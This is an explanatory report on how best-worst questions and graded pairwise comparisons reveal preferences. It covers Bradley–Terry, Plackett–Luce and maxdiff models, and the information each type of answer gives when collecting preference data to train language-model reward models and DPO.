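# What best-versus-worst comparisons reveal about preferences that graded pairs do not

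## Noisy choice, best-worst questions and graded pairs

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them. Market researchers, health economists and psychologists often ask a person to pick one option from a set, and use many such picks to work out how much the person values each option. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also collect comparisons, because they train these models towards the responses that people prefer. They usually show a person two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. A best-worst question shows three or more and asks for the best and the worst. The two questions give different information about the same preferences, and a little theory about how people choose explains why.

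### Utility and noise

People are not consistent when they choose. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to judge pairs of chatbot responses, then to judge the same pairs again three days later with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choosing at random would have given about 50%.

A random-utility model makes use of this inconsistency. It gives each option a utility, a number representing how much the person prefers it. Each time the person looks at the options, random noise, such as a skimmed sentence or a detail noticed only on the second reading, raises or lowers each utility, and the person picks the option with the highest total. The noise often changes the pick when two utilities are close but rarely when they are far apart, so how often a person picks one option over another indicates the gap between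 their utilities.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this account for pairs in 1927, and the economist Daniel McFadden extended it to larger sets in 1974. *An Introduction to the Application of (case 1) Best-Worst Scaling* (Louviere, Lings and colleagues, 2013) points out that the theory needs people to make errors. If someone always chose consistently, their choices would reveal the order of the options but not the distances between them.

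It also needs a stable utility underneath the noise, which is open to dispute. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's preferences. They argue that some annotators have no opinion on what they are judging and answer anyway, while others form one on the spot from cues in the context. In two RLHF datasets, they found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, which simple random noise would not do. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Their argument is strongest for judgments about values. For a question like which of two explanations is clearer, a fixed utility plus noise is probably a fair first approximation, and most of the mathematics of preference data starts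 from it.

### The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models

To get from utilities to probabilities, one has to choose a shape for the noise. The convenient choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with a separate and independent draw for each option. Write uᵢ for the utility of option i. The chance that a person prefers i to j is then

P(i over j) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

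This is the Bradley–Terry model. The expression on the right is the logistic function of the gap, usually written σ(uᵢ − uⱼ). It equals one half when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the model in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Thurstone's version has normally distributed noise, and the two usually fit data about equally well.

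The running example has four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, with utilities 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

| Pair | Gap | Odds on the better response | Chance of preferring it | Chance of the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C or C–D | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 61% |
| A–C or B–D | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 79% |
| A–D | 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 91% |

The odds multiply as the gaps add, so three gaps of 1 give odds of 2.7 × 2.7 × 2.7, or about 20 to 1. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the whole model. Adjacent pairs are noisy enough that a person who judges A–B, B–C and C–D once each has only a 39% chance of getting all three the expected way round. The last column assumes fresh noise on each occasion. On that assumption, a gap of about 1.4 would produce the 68% agreement in the three-day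 test, though the real pairs no doubt had a mixture of gaps.

Only gaps matter. Add 100 to all four utilities and nothing in the table moves, because the formula contains nothing but the difference uᵢ − uⱼ. A quantity is identifiable if infinitely many answers would fix it uniquely, and under this model the gaps are identifiable while the overall level is not. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe the usual conventions for choosing a level, which are to make the utilities sum to zero, as they do in the example, or to set one option's utility to zero. Neither convention adds knowledge. Four superb responses and four dreadful ones would draw exactly the same choices if their gaps were the same. (The unit of the gaps is partly conventional too, since it depends on a scale factor that rises as choices become less noisy.)

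With more than two options, the same noise leads to the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top down. The chance that a person picks option i as the best of the options still left is

exp(uᵢ) / (the sum of exp(uₖ) over every option k still left)

The person sets the winner aside and repeats the choice among the rest. The probability of the complete ranking is the product of the probabilities at each step. For the four responses, the exponentials are 4.48, 1.65, 0.61 and 0.22, so A comes first with probability 4.48/6.96, or 64%. B then comes first among the remaining three with probability 67%, and C beats D with probability 73%. Multiplying these gives 31% for the ranking A, B, C, D, which is the most likely of the 24 possible rankings. With only two options, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

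Both models make assumptions that can fail. In Plackett–Luce, the odds of picking A rather than B as best are 2.7 to 1 whatever else is on the screen, a property that Fang and colleagues trace to psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom. The standard counterexample is a commuter who is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus. If an identical blue bus is added, the axiom implies that the probability of driving drops from a half to a third, but one would expect it to stay at a half, with the two buses splitting the rest. Near-duplicate responses to a prompt would cause the same problem in any question that shows several responses at once. Bradley–Terry cannot represent a cycle, in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of utilities produces one.

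### The best-worst question

Jordan Louviere, then at the University of Alberta, invented the best-worst question in 1987. He wanted to see what would happen if people picked the worst option in each set as well as the best. He built a small task and gave it to a doctoral student, Tulin Erdem, who completed it and asked how it worked. Louviere replied that he had no idea. Louviere, Flynn and Marley tell this story in the standard textbook, *Best-Worst Scaling*. The first published application, by Adam Finn and Louviere in 1992, found that public concern about food safety was low.

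The method has three cases, which differ in what the person chooses among:

- In the object case, the options are whole things with no further structure, such as four airlines, and the person picks the best and the worst.
- In the profile case, the person sees a single description, such as one airline ticket with its price, travel time and number of stops, and picks its most and least attractive features.
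- In the multi-profile case, the person sees three or more such descriptions and picks the best and the worst of them.

To give a best-worst answer, a person chooses both the best and the worst option from a set of three or more. We use the object case here because responses to a prompt are whole things, not assembled from a list of attributes.

Louviere and colleagues give the example of a traveller who picks an airline from one alliance only when no airline from a rival alliance is on offer. That traveller's best choices reveal little about which of the unpopular airlines is the least liked. The researcher could find out by building new sets from the unpopular airlines, but it is easier to also ask for the worst option in a set the traveller has already read.

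The 2013 tutorial by Louviere and colleagues shows this in real data. They asked 420 Sydney residents about six destinations for a weekend away. Each person saw ten sets of three and marked the destinations they were most and least likely to visit. Every destination appeared five times, and every two destinations appeared together twice. A destination's score is its "most" count minus its "least" count, so it can range from −5 to +5. For one respondent whose answers they work through, the "most" choices alone could not separate the bottom two destinations, but adding the "least" choices put them in order.

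Comparing every pair also becomes impractical as the number of options grows. Six options take 15 questions, but the 72 academic journals in the tutorial's second study form 2,556 pairs. A survey could instead ask about a selection of pairs, so this is an argument against exhaustive pairing more than against pairs in general. The tutorial also assumes that people choose the extremes of a set more reliably than the middle. How people arrive at their two picks is a separate question, with competing formulas such as the maxdiff model, in which the person in effect chooses a pair by the size of the gap in value between its two options.

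### Graded pairs

Graded pairs move through the quality order in small steps. In the simplest version, each pair contains two options that are next to each other in the order (A with B, B with C, C with D). The annotator simply chooses one option from each pair, and "graded" refers to which pairs are shown.

Dataset builders also grade the answer itself by asking the annotator for a strength label, which records how much better the preferred option is. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, annotators had to rate one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other and could not call a tie. Other schemes have more steps. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) mentions labels ranging from "negligibly better" to "significantly better", and some early work on language models used an eight-point scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for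 Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the general form, in which each answer has a direction (which response won) and a strength (a whole number from 1 upwards).

A strength label is a person's report of the gap, not a direct measurement of it. The labels are ordered words, and turning them into the numbers 1, 2 and 3 assumes equal steps between them. The paper on uncertainty-normalized margins does this by default, but the equal spacing is a convention. Annotators also often disagree. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, agreement among people who judged the same pair was 0.489 for direction and strength together, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper describes this as moderate. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), again collected three to five judgments per pair and kept the three that agreed most in strength, which makes the labels more consistent but hides some of the disagreement.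 Labels for small differences are especially unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs that people had marked "much better", because the "slightly better" answers were too inconsistent when repeated.

The two kinds of grading need not match. One annotator can call A "much better" than B, though the gap is only 1, and another can call A only "slightly better" than D.

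### Picking the extremes, or being handed them

Suppose an annotator reads four responses, A to D, and names A as best and D as worst. That is one of twelve possible answers, because there are four choices for best and then three for worst. The answer also places B and C between A and D.

Now suppose a dataset builder already has reason to think A is far better than D and pairs the two, leaving out B and C. This is an assigned extreme pair. If an annotator judges it, only two answers are possible, and one of them comes up 95% of the time. If the builder instead fills in the label from existing scores, no person has compared A and D.

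Assigned pairs are common in AI training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes mathematical data in which a correct solution is the preferred response and an incorrect one is the rejected response. Another recipe pairs the highest-rated of several responses with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. If the builder always chose the lowest-rated response instead, every pair would contain the best- and worst-rated responses. In a data file, such a pair looks the same as a best-worst answer with the middle options removed. Both show one prompt with A preferred and D rejected, so only a record of how the pair was made can distinguish them.

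### From pairs to a trained model

Developers use preference pairs to train a language model in one of two ways. In the first, they train a reward model to score responses. This is typically an existing language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, r. For each pair, they adjust the reward model to reduce the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where "chosen" is the response that won and "rejected" the one that lost. This is the Bradley–Terry model with r in place of utility, so the pairs identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning then moves the language model towards responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The second way, direct preference optimization (DPO), has no separate reward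 model. It uses the same loss but replaces r with β log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the language model in training gives to the response, π₀ is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to it, and β is a constant that the developer sets. Training thus raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with their starting probabilities. Lambert notes that developers who have collected strength labels mostly discard them at this point and keep only the winner and the loser.

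A developer with a fixed annotation budget could pay annotators to compare A with B, B with C and C with D, or to take one longer look at all four responses and pick the best and worst. The money could also go toward generating and scoring more responses, so that software can pair the top with the bottom without human judgment. The most informative option depends on what the developer wants to know. That may be whether B is better than C or how far A stands above D, and a comparison that nearly settles one of these questions can leave the other almost as uncertain as before.

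## How people pick a best and a worst

An annotator who names A as best and D as worst might have chosen A first and then looked for the worst of the rest, or she might have ranked all four and reported the top and bottom. To estimate gaps from such answers, an analyst needs a formula for the probability of each possible answer, and every formula depends on a guess about how the person chose. *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices* (Marley and Louviere, 2005) set out the main families of models. Analysts mostly use three models, which give almost the same probabilities in the running example. All three also assume that the worst option is the one with the lowest utility, and that assumption has proved more doubtful than the choice of model.

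### Three models of the same answer

The maxdiff model (for "maximum difference") supposes that the person considers every ordered pair of options, one as best and the other as worst, and picks the pair with the widest gap, give or take some noise. The chance of picking i as best and j as worst is

P(i best, j worst) = exp(uᵢ − uⱼ) / (the sum of exp(uₖ − uₗ) over every ordered pair k, l)

Four responses make twelve ordered pairs. The exponential of the A–D gap is 20.1, and the exponentials for all twelve pairs add up to 44.4, so the chance of "A best, D worst" is 20.1/44.4, or 45%.

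Few people would compare all 12 possible best-worst pairs in a set of four options, let alone the 90 in a set of ten, but a simpler process gives the same formula. The person picks a best from the whole set by the usual logit rule, separately picks a worst by the same rule with the signs of the utilities reversed, and starts again if both picks are the same option.

The sequential model has the person pick the best first and then the worst of what remains:

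P(i best, j worst) = exp(uᵢ) / (the sum of exp(uₖ) over all options) × exp(−uⱼ) / (the sum of exp(−uₖ) over all options except i)

A is best with probability 64%, and D is then the worst of B, C and D with probability 67%, so the probability of both choices is 43%. Choosing the worst first gives the same 43% here, but only because the four utilities are symmetrical around zero. The models' names can be misleading. According to de Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, most software packages that offer a "MaxDiff" model actually fit this sequential one.

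In the single-ranking model, the person forms one noisy ranking of everything and reports its two ends. If the ranking follows Plackett–Luce, two rankings produce the answer "A best, D worst". A, B, C, D has probability 31% and A, C, B, D has 14%, for a total of 45%. Listing rankings gets tedious with larger sets, so de Palma and Kilani derive a formula that avoids it. Write bᵢ for the chance that i is the best of all, and b_Z for the chance that the best is somewhere in a group Z. Then

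P(i best, j worst) = bᵢ × (the sum of (−1)^|Z| × bⱼ / (bⱼ + b_Z) over every group Z of the other options, including the empty group)

The sum is the chance that j loses to all the others. For D, it is 1 − 0.12 − 0.27 + 0.09 = 0.70, where 0.12 is the chance that D beats B and 0.27 is the chance that D beats C. The chance that D beats both, 0.09, is added back because the subtractions counted that case twice. Multiplying 0.64 by 0.70 again gives 45%.

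| Model | A best and D worst | A best | D worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxdiff | 45% | 68% | 68% |
| Sequential, best first | 43% | 64% | 67% |
| Single ranking (Plackett–Luce) | 45% | 64% | 70% |

In the last row, people find the worst response more reliably than the best, even though A is as far above the average as D is below it. This happens because the Gumbel noise behind Plackett–Luce has a longer tail upwards than downwards. Large boosts are therefore more common than equally large drops, so D comes out best 3% of the time, while A comes out worst only 0.6% of the time. De Palma and Kilani prove that if a person reads both answers off one ranking, best and worst choices cannot both follow the logit formula unless every option is equally likely to be picked as best. An analyst who wants worst choices to follow the formula can build the ranking from the bottom up, but then the best choices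 no longer do.

### Telling the models apart

Maxdiff and the sequential model have different formulas but make similar predictions. Once the best option is chosen, both give the same probabilities for the worst. The only difference is a small one in how often each option is chosen as best. Even if maxdiff were true and the analyst knew the utilities, it would take about 300 answers to the same four-response question before the evidence favoured maxdiff over the sequential model by 20 to 1. In practice it would take more, because the analyst also has to estimate the utilities, and the estimates under each model can shift to fit the data.

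There are sharper tests. Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008), in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*, proved that maxdiff holds exactly when the answers meet three conditions:

- "A best, D worst" must be more common than "D best, A worst" by the same ratio in every set that contains both. In the running example the ratio is 403 to 1, whatever else is on the screen.
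- Within a set, the chance of an answer times the chance of its reverse must come to the same number for every pair. Marley and colleagues call this 2-invertibility.
- For any three options r, s and t, the chances of "r best, s worst", "s best, t worst" and "t best, r worst" must multiply to the same number as the chances of the three reversed answers.

The sequential model also passes the three-option test, so this test cannot distinguish it from maxdiff, but 2-invertibility can. The 2-invertibility test divides the product for C and D by the product for A and B. Under maxdiff, the result must be 1. In the running example, it is 3.3 under the sequential model and 20 under the single-ranking model.

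The test is hard to run because it depends on rare answers. "B best, A worst" has a probability below 1% in all three models, so an analyst would need thousands of answers to one question to estimate it, and annotation projects typically collect a handful. The single-ranking idea is even harder to test without assuming Plackett–Luce. Doignon writes in *On the best-worst choice model of Marley and Louviere* that Marley asked which patterns of answers such a model could produce, and worked on the question on and off from 2006 with several collaborators.

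It may be easier to record more than the answer, such as which of the two picks came first and how long each took. These records give the analyst some direct evidence about the process. Marley and colleagues also allow for a milder failure, in which people are noisier on some sets than on others. They give each set its own exponent, a scale factor that multiplies all the gaps in that set.

### Counting instead of fitting

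Many analysts skip the models and count, as in the weekend-destination survey. Dividing the count by the number of times an option appeared gives a best-minus-worst score between −1 and +1:

(times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

Maxdiff justifies scoring each option by its best count minus its worst count. To fit the model, one multiplies the probabilities of all the answers. Each time someone picks option i as best, the product gains a factor exp(uᵢ), and each time someone picks it as worst, a factor exp(−uᵢ). The denominators depend on which sets people saw, not on what they answered. So the answers affect the fit only through the scores, and two datasets with the same sets and the same scores give the same estimated utilities. *Models of best-worst choice and ranking among multiattribute options (profiles)* (2012) proves a version of this result for options made up of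 several attributes.

The scores are still not equal to the utilities, or even proportional to them. If many people answered the four-response question according to maxdiff, the scores would be about 0.67, 0.16, −0.16 and −0.67. The true gaps between neighbours are all 1, but the scores put B and C only 0.33 apart and A and B 0.50 apart. With gaps a tenth of the size, the scores would be close to 0.10, 0.03, −0.03 and −0.10, with about equal steps between them. Scores are therefore nearly proportional to utilities when choices are noisy relative to the gaps. When choices are less noisy, the scores still order the options reasonably well but distort the distances between them. For example, an option that is picked as best every time gets +1 whether it is slightly or vastly better than the rest.

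An option's score also depends on which other options it is shown with. When B is shown only with C and D, its score rises from 0.16 to 0.70, higher than A's score in the full set. The balanced design of the weekend-destination survey avoided this problem. A dataset in which each prompt has its own responses lacks that balance, so scores from different prompts are not comparable.

### Is the worst option just the least good one?

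So far, this report has given each option a single utility, with people tending to pick high-utility options as best and low-utility options as worst. *The best of times and the worst of times are interchangeable* (Hawkins, Marley and colleagues, 2014) provides the strongest support for this. Participants picked the best option, the worst option or both, in one experiment about the areas of shapes and another about mobile phones. The options they often picked as best were the ones they rarely picked as worst, and asking for both did not change either answer. A model with a single scale, reversed for worst choices, also fit the choices and response times well.

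Huls, Lancsar and colleagues, in *Two for the price of one* (2022), got a much less tidy result from a larger randomized experiment. They showed Australian taxpayers 16 sets of three options for reducing obesity. Two were policies that varied in type, effectiveness and cost in extra tax, and the third was to do nothing new. Chance decided which of three tasks each person got:

- In the best-worst task, 997 people picked the best of the three and then the worst of the remaining two.
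- In the best-best task, 926 people picked the best and then the better of the remaining two.
- In the ranking task, 1,012 people numbered the options from one to three.

All three tasks produce a full ranking of three options, so the researchers could fit the same model to each. Picking the worse of two options is logically the same as picking the better one, so the second step isolates the effect of the word "worst".

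| Task | Tax accepted per point of obesity reduction, first choice | Same, second choice | Consistency of first choice | Consistency of second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-worst | $5.77 | $7.71 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Best-best | $5.72 | $6.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Ranking | $5.44 | $6.40 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The dollar figures are the extra tax per year that people would accept for one percentage point less obesity. Consistency is a scale factor, measured relative to the first choice in the best-worst task. The dollar figures changed between first and second choices, which extra noise alone would not cause. Noise shrinks every preference weight by the same factor, and each dollar figure is a ratio of two weights, so it would stay the same. Huls and colleagues tested whether one set of weights could fit both choices if the amount of noise could differ, and rejected this in all three tasks. The misfit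 was largest in the best-worst task, with a test statistic of 860, compared with 508 for best-best and 187 for ranking.

Second choices gave higher dollar figures even in the tasks where nobody picked a worst, so part of the shift comes from choosing later or from choosing among the remaining options. The drop in consistency to 0.39 seems specific to picking a worst, because consistency stayed at 0.73 when people made the logically identical choice in the best-best task. The worst picks were so noisy that adding them raised the standard error of the best-worst dollar figure from $0.47 to $0.69, although the paper reports efficiency gains for all three methods overall. First choices also differed across the tasks, even after allowing for noise, but this is less concerning because a test on nearly 47,000 first choices can detect tiny differences, and the dollar figures for those choices were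 close.

Huls and colleagues conclude that researchers should generally ask only for the best, and use best-best or ranking if they need more. Ranking was found easy by 69% of people, compared with 63% for picking a best and 59% for picking a worst. But the options in that study were descriptions built from attributes (the multi-profile case), and people always picked the worst from the two options left over. Picking the one bad response out of four may well be easier. For whole objects, *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (2026), a study of life values, has the opposite conclusion in its title.

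Researchers also disagree about which pick people are surer of. *Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks* (2014) likewise rejects a common process behind the two answers, but finds that people tend to choose the worst first and that asking for the worst produces larger coefficients, meaning less noise. The working-paper version interprets this to mean that people are surer about what they like least than about what they like most. In the obesity survey, the worst choice always came second, which may be the wrong order for many people. That might explain some of the conflict, but nobody seems to have shown that it does.

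Some differences between best and worst answers come from the order of the list. In *Preferences for public involvement in health service decisions*, people picked the characteristic at the top of the list as best 34% of the time and the one at the bottom 31% of the time. For worst, it was 31% at the top and 35% at the bottom. Shuffling the order stops position from favouring particular options. Differences in taste between people can also make best and worst answers seem inconsistent. *What are colorectal cancer survivors’ preferences for dietary advice?* (2017) found different willingness to pay from best and worst choices, and suggests that some people liked telephone calls and group discussions while others disliked them. Many people can pick such an option as best and many others can pick it as worst, even though each person's answers are coherent.

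### Avoiding faults and seeking merits

The same person may use one standard to pick the best and another to pick the worst. The cancer survivors' study provides slight evidence of this. Almost everyone except younger men picked the advice delivered by email as worst, so they may have rejected it on that feature without weighing the rest.

Geržinič, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating decision rule differences between ‘best’ and ‘worst’ choices*, tested directly whether people use different standards to pick a best and a worst. They showed 108 residents and commuters in Ljubljana twelve sets of five park-and-ride facilities, which differed in cost, travel times, and the type and frequency of public transport. People picked the best, then the worst, then the best and the worst of what was left. The researchers fitted a model with a parameter that can vary between two extremes.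 At one extreme, a person adds up pluses and minuses, so a short journey can make up for a high price. At the other, the person counts only the ways an option is worse than the others, and no strength makes up for a weakness.

The fitted setting for best choices was at the extreme of adding up pluses and minuses, while the setting for worst choices was in between, fairly close to counting only losses. Giving worst choices their own setting improved the fit by a statistically significant but small amount, about 5.5 points of log-likelihood on a total of 5,346. By the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, a model that added up pluses and minuses throughout, with a different amount of noise at each stage, still did slightly better. When the second "best" choice also had its own setting, one version of the model put it near the setting for worst choices, but with a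 lot of uncertainty. So the change may come from choosing later as much as from looking for the worst. The relative weights of the attributes hardly changed between most of the models.

A small example shows how using different standards for best and worst would affect preference data. One response contains a brilliant explanation and a false claim, and another is plain and correct. Give the brilliant one 3 points of merit and 2 of fault, and the plain one 1 point of merit and no fault. Suppose merits and faults count equally when annotators look for the best. Both responses then have a utility of 1 and are equally likely to be chosen. Now suppose faults count double and merits count half when annotators look for the worst. The brilliant response drops to −2.5 and the plain one to 0.5, a gap of 3, so people choosing between the two would call the brilliant one worse 95% of the time. A model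 with a single utility for each response would be a compromise that describes neither kind of choice correctly. The best-minus-worst score has the same weakness, because a response that people often name best and just as often name worst scores zero, the same as one that nobody names.

The remedy is to keep the two picks separate in the data and fit each on its own first. If the weights for worst equal the weights for best multiplied by a single negative constant, the picks differ only in how noisy they are, and one utility with two scale factors fits both. If the ratios between the weights change, as the dollar figures did in the obesity survey, people are judging best and worst by different standards, and "A best, D worst" means that A had the most merit and D had the most serious faults. Storing that answer as a single preference for A over D loses this distinction, and refitting best-worst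 answers as ordinary pairs also introduces bias.

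## How much one answer tells

Suppose an annotator picks A as best and D as worst, using the same standard for both picks and answering as the maxdiff model predicts. A dataset builder can measure the value of her answer by counting the pairs it orders, or by calculating how far it narrows down the ranking or how precisely it fixes the utilities. These measures disagree most about pairs that are far apart.

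### Counting orders

The best of n options is preferred to the other n − 1, and the other n − 1 are all preferred to the worst. Both counts include the best-worst pair, so one best-worst answer gives the order of 2(n − 1) − 1 = 2n − 3 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| Options in the set | Pairs | Settled by the best alone | Settled by best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
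| 5 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 17 |

When an annotator picks the best and worst of four responses, only the order of the middle two, B and C, remains unknown. With ten responses, the eight in the middle form 28 pairs whose order is unknown. She still settles more pairs per response she reads with ten responses (1.7) than with four (1.25) or two (0.5), but these figures don't account for how hard it is to keep ten responses in mind.

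The count also depends on the answer being right. Under maxdiff, an average answer to the four-response question gets 4.2 of its five orders right, or 84%, compared with 82% for separate questions about randomly chosen pairs. But the errors in a best-worst answer are correlated. An annotator who wrongly names B as worst puts both C and D above it, so five orders from one answer provide less information than five separate judgments.

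Some orders are also less useful than others. One of the five is A over D, which the builder might have guessed. Adjacent pairs are very efficient by this count when the answers are A over B, B over C and C over D, which together imply all six orders. But all three answers come out that way only 39% of the time, and the builder must already know the order to pick the adjacent pairs.

### Narrowing down the ranking

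Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that is certain in advance has none. In the running example, the answer to an adjacent pair has 0.84 bits, and the answer to the assigned extreme pair A–D has 0.28. A best-worst answer has 2.35 bits, out of a maximum of 3.58 for twelve possible answers.

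Part of this unpredictability is noise. If two responses are exactly tied, the answer has one bit of entropy, but a builder who knows about the tie learns nothing from it. The amount a builder learns from an answer is its entropy minus the noise. Suppose the builder knows that the four utilities are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 but not which response has which, so all 24 arrangements are equally likely. If the builder picks two responses at random and asks which is better, both answers are equally likely, and the entropy is 1 bit. For someone who knew the arrangement, the answer would still have 0.64 bits of entropy on average, all of it noise. The builder therefore learns 0.36 bits about the arrangement from the answer.

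| Question | Entropy if the arrangement is unknown | Entropy from noise alone | Information about the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two random responses is better? | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Which of the four is best? | 2.00 | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| Which are the best and the worst? | 3.58 | 2.35 | 1.23 |

The best-worst answer reveals more than three times as much as the random pair. It requires reading four responses instead of two, but two pair questions covering the same four responses would reveal only 0.72 bits in total. A full ranking under the Plackett–Luce model would reveal 1.40 bits, and the best-worst answer reveals nearly 90% of that.

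The same subtraction explains why an answer about an assigned extreme pair reveals so little. If a builder already knows that A is far better than D, the builder learns nothing about their order from the answer, and all 0.28 bits are noise. But if the builder knew that two responses were three units apart and not which was better, one answer would reveal 0.72 bits, compared with 0.16 for two responses known to be one unit apart. A best-worst answer is informative because the annotator has to find A and D among the four responses. When a scoring program finds them instead, the information comes from the program, along with its mistakes. The annotator's judgment of the assigned pair is then mostly useful as a check on the program's scores, because an answer of "D" would be very surprising.

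### Measuring a gap

Knowing the order of two responses does not tell the builder how far apart they are. Fisher information measures how precisely one answer lets a quantity be estimated. For a pair with gap g, write p = σ(g) for the chance that the annotator prefers the better response. A small increase in g raises the log-probability of that answer at the rate 1 − p, and lowers the log-probability of the opposite answer at the rate p. Fisher information is the average square of these rates:

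p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

After N answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(N p(1 − p)).

| Pair | Gap | Information about the gap | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 0.197 | 127 |
| A–C | 2 | 0.105 | 238 |
| A–D | 3 | 0.045 | 553 |

One answer gives the most information, 0.25, when the responses are tied. As the gap grows from 0 to 1, the chance of preferring the better response rises from 50% to 73%, which a modest number of answers can detect. As the gap grows from 3 to 4, that chance rises only from 95% to 98%. Builders therefore learn little about exactly how far A is above D by asking about the two directly.

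This conclusion depends on measuring every gap to the same absolute precision. A builder might instead accept a standard error of 20% of the gap, which allows an error of 0.6 on A–D but only 0.2 on A–B. A–B would still need 127 answers, while A–C and A–D would need about 60 each. The result is similar when responses share features.

### When responses share features

So far we have given each response its own unknown utility, which means comparing A with B reveals nothing about responses to other prompts. A reward model has to generalize, so it computes the utility of every response from features of the text. Each comparison helps set the weights on those features, which are the same for every response.

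Take the simplest case, in which utility is w times the amount of a single feature, such as clarity, and the developer wants to learn the weight w. If two responses differ by d in clarity, their gap is wd. An error of 0.1 in w shifts the gap by 0.1d, so answers about pairs with a large d are more sensitive to w. The information about the weight is

d² p(1 − p)

If w is 1, the feature differences equal the gaps, and the information is 0.20 for a gap of 1, 0.42 for a gap of 2 and 0.41 for a gap of 3. The wide pairs now give about twice as much information as the adjacent ones, although their answers are more predictable.

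The advantage does not grow forever. Since d = g/w, the best gap is the one that maximizes g² p(1 − p), or equivalently its logarithm, 2 log g + log p + log(1 − p). The derivative of p with respect to g is p(1 − p), so the derivative of the logarithm is 2/g + (1 − p) − p. Setting it to zero gives

2/g = 2p − 1

The information is highest, at 0.44, when the gap is about 2.4 and the better response wins about 92% of the time. The value of w changes the feature difference needed to reach that gap, but not the 92%. The peak is fairly flat, so any pair whose better response wins between 86% and 96% of the time gives about 90% of the maximum or more. At a gap of 5, however, the information falls to 0.17, less than an adjacent pair gives.

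Under maxdiff, a best-worst answer gives 0.96 units of information about the same weight. If a developer instead split the four responses into two pairs, asking about A–C and B–D would give 0.84 in total. But the developer would need to know the order already to choose that split, and random pairing would give only 0.61 on average.

The 92% figure is easy to apply too broadly. To choose a pair at the peak, the developer first needs a rough estimate of the gap, which in practice comes from a model trained on earlier answers. The calculation also assumes that the logistic curve holds at wide gaps, where wrong answers should be rare, but real annotators sometimes click the wrong button or stop reading. Suppose one answer in ten is a coin flip, and the developer knows this rate. The information at gaps of 1, 2 and 3 then drops to 0.15, 0.27 and 0.18, and the peak moves to a gap of about 2. The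 widest of these pairs loses more than half its information because most of the surprising answers to it are now accidents. Utility may also rise steeply with clarity at first and then level off, and comparing only the clearest response with the muddiest would not show where that happens.

The largest departure from the 92% rule comes when responses differ in more than one feature. Suppose clarity and accuracy each have a weight of 1, and one response is 3 units clearer while the other is 3 units more accurate. The reward gap is zero, so the answer is a coin flip. If the weight on accuracy were known, this comparison would give 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 units of information about the weight on clarity, five times the single-feature maximum. When neither weight is known, the answer indicates which is larger but nothing about their sum, which the developer has to learn from pairs where one response is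 better overall. A reward model can therefore learn a great deal from close calls if they are close because large differences cancel out. The 92% rule applies only to learning a weight from pairs that differ in one direction. Which reward gap works best in DPO is a separate, empirical question.

### What an extra pick is worth

Market researchers have long studied the shared-feature case, because their surveys often describe products by attributes such as price and size. Vermeulen, Goos and Vandebroek (2010), in *Obtaining more information from conjoint experiments by best-worst choices*, derived the Fisher information for the maxdiff model and found that picking both the best and the worst option gives considerably more information than picking only the best.

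The working paper *Rank-order conjoint experiments*, published in 2011 as *Rank-order choice-based conjoint experiments*, gives detailed figures for ranking. Its formula assumes the Plackett–Luce model and adds the information from picking the best, the average information from picking the best of what remains, and so on down the list. None of these terms can be negative. In the running example, which has a single feature, the best pick gives information of 0.62 about the weight, the second-best adds 0.49 and the third adds 0.26.

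Vermeulen and colleagues simulated surveys of 50 people in which each person saw nine sets of four products, and each product had five attributes. Adding a second-best pick improved the accuracy of the estimated weights by about 60% over the best pick alone, so a survey could reach the same accuracy with 38% fewer people. Adding the third rank improved accuracy by roughly another 30%, which would save a further 23% of the people. In a version with twelve sets of three, ranking all three products improved accuracy by about 50%.

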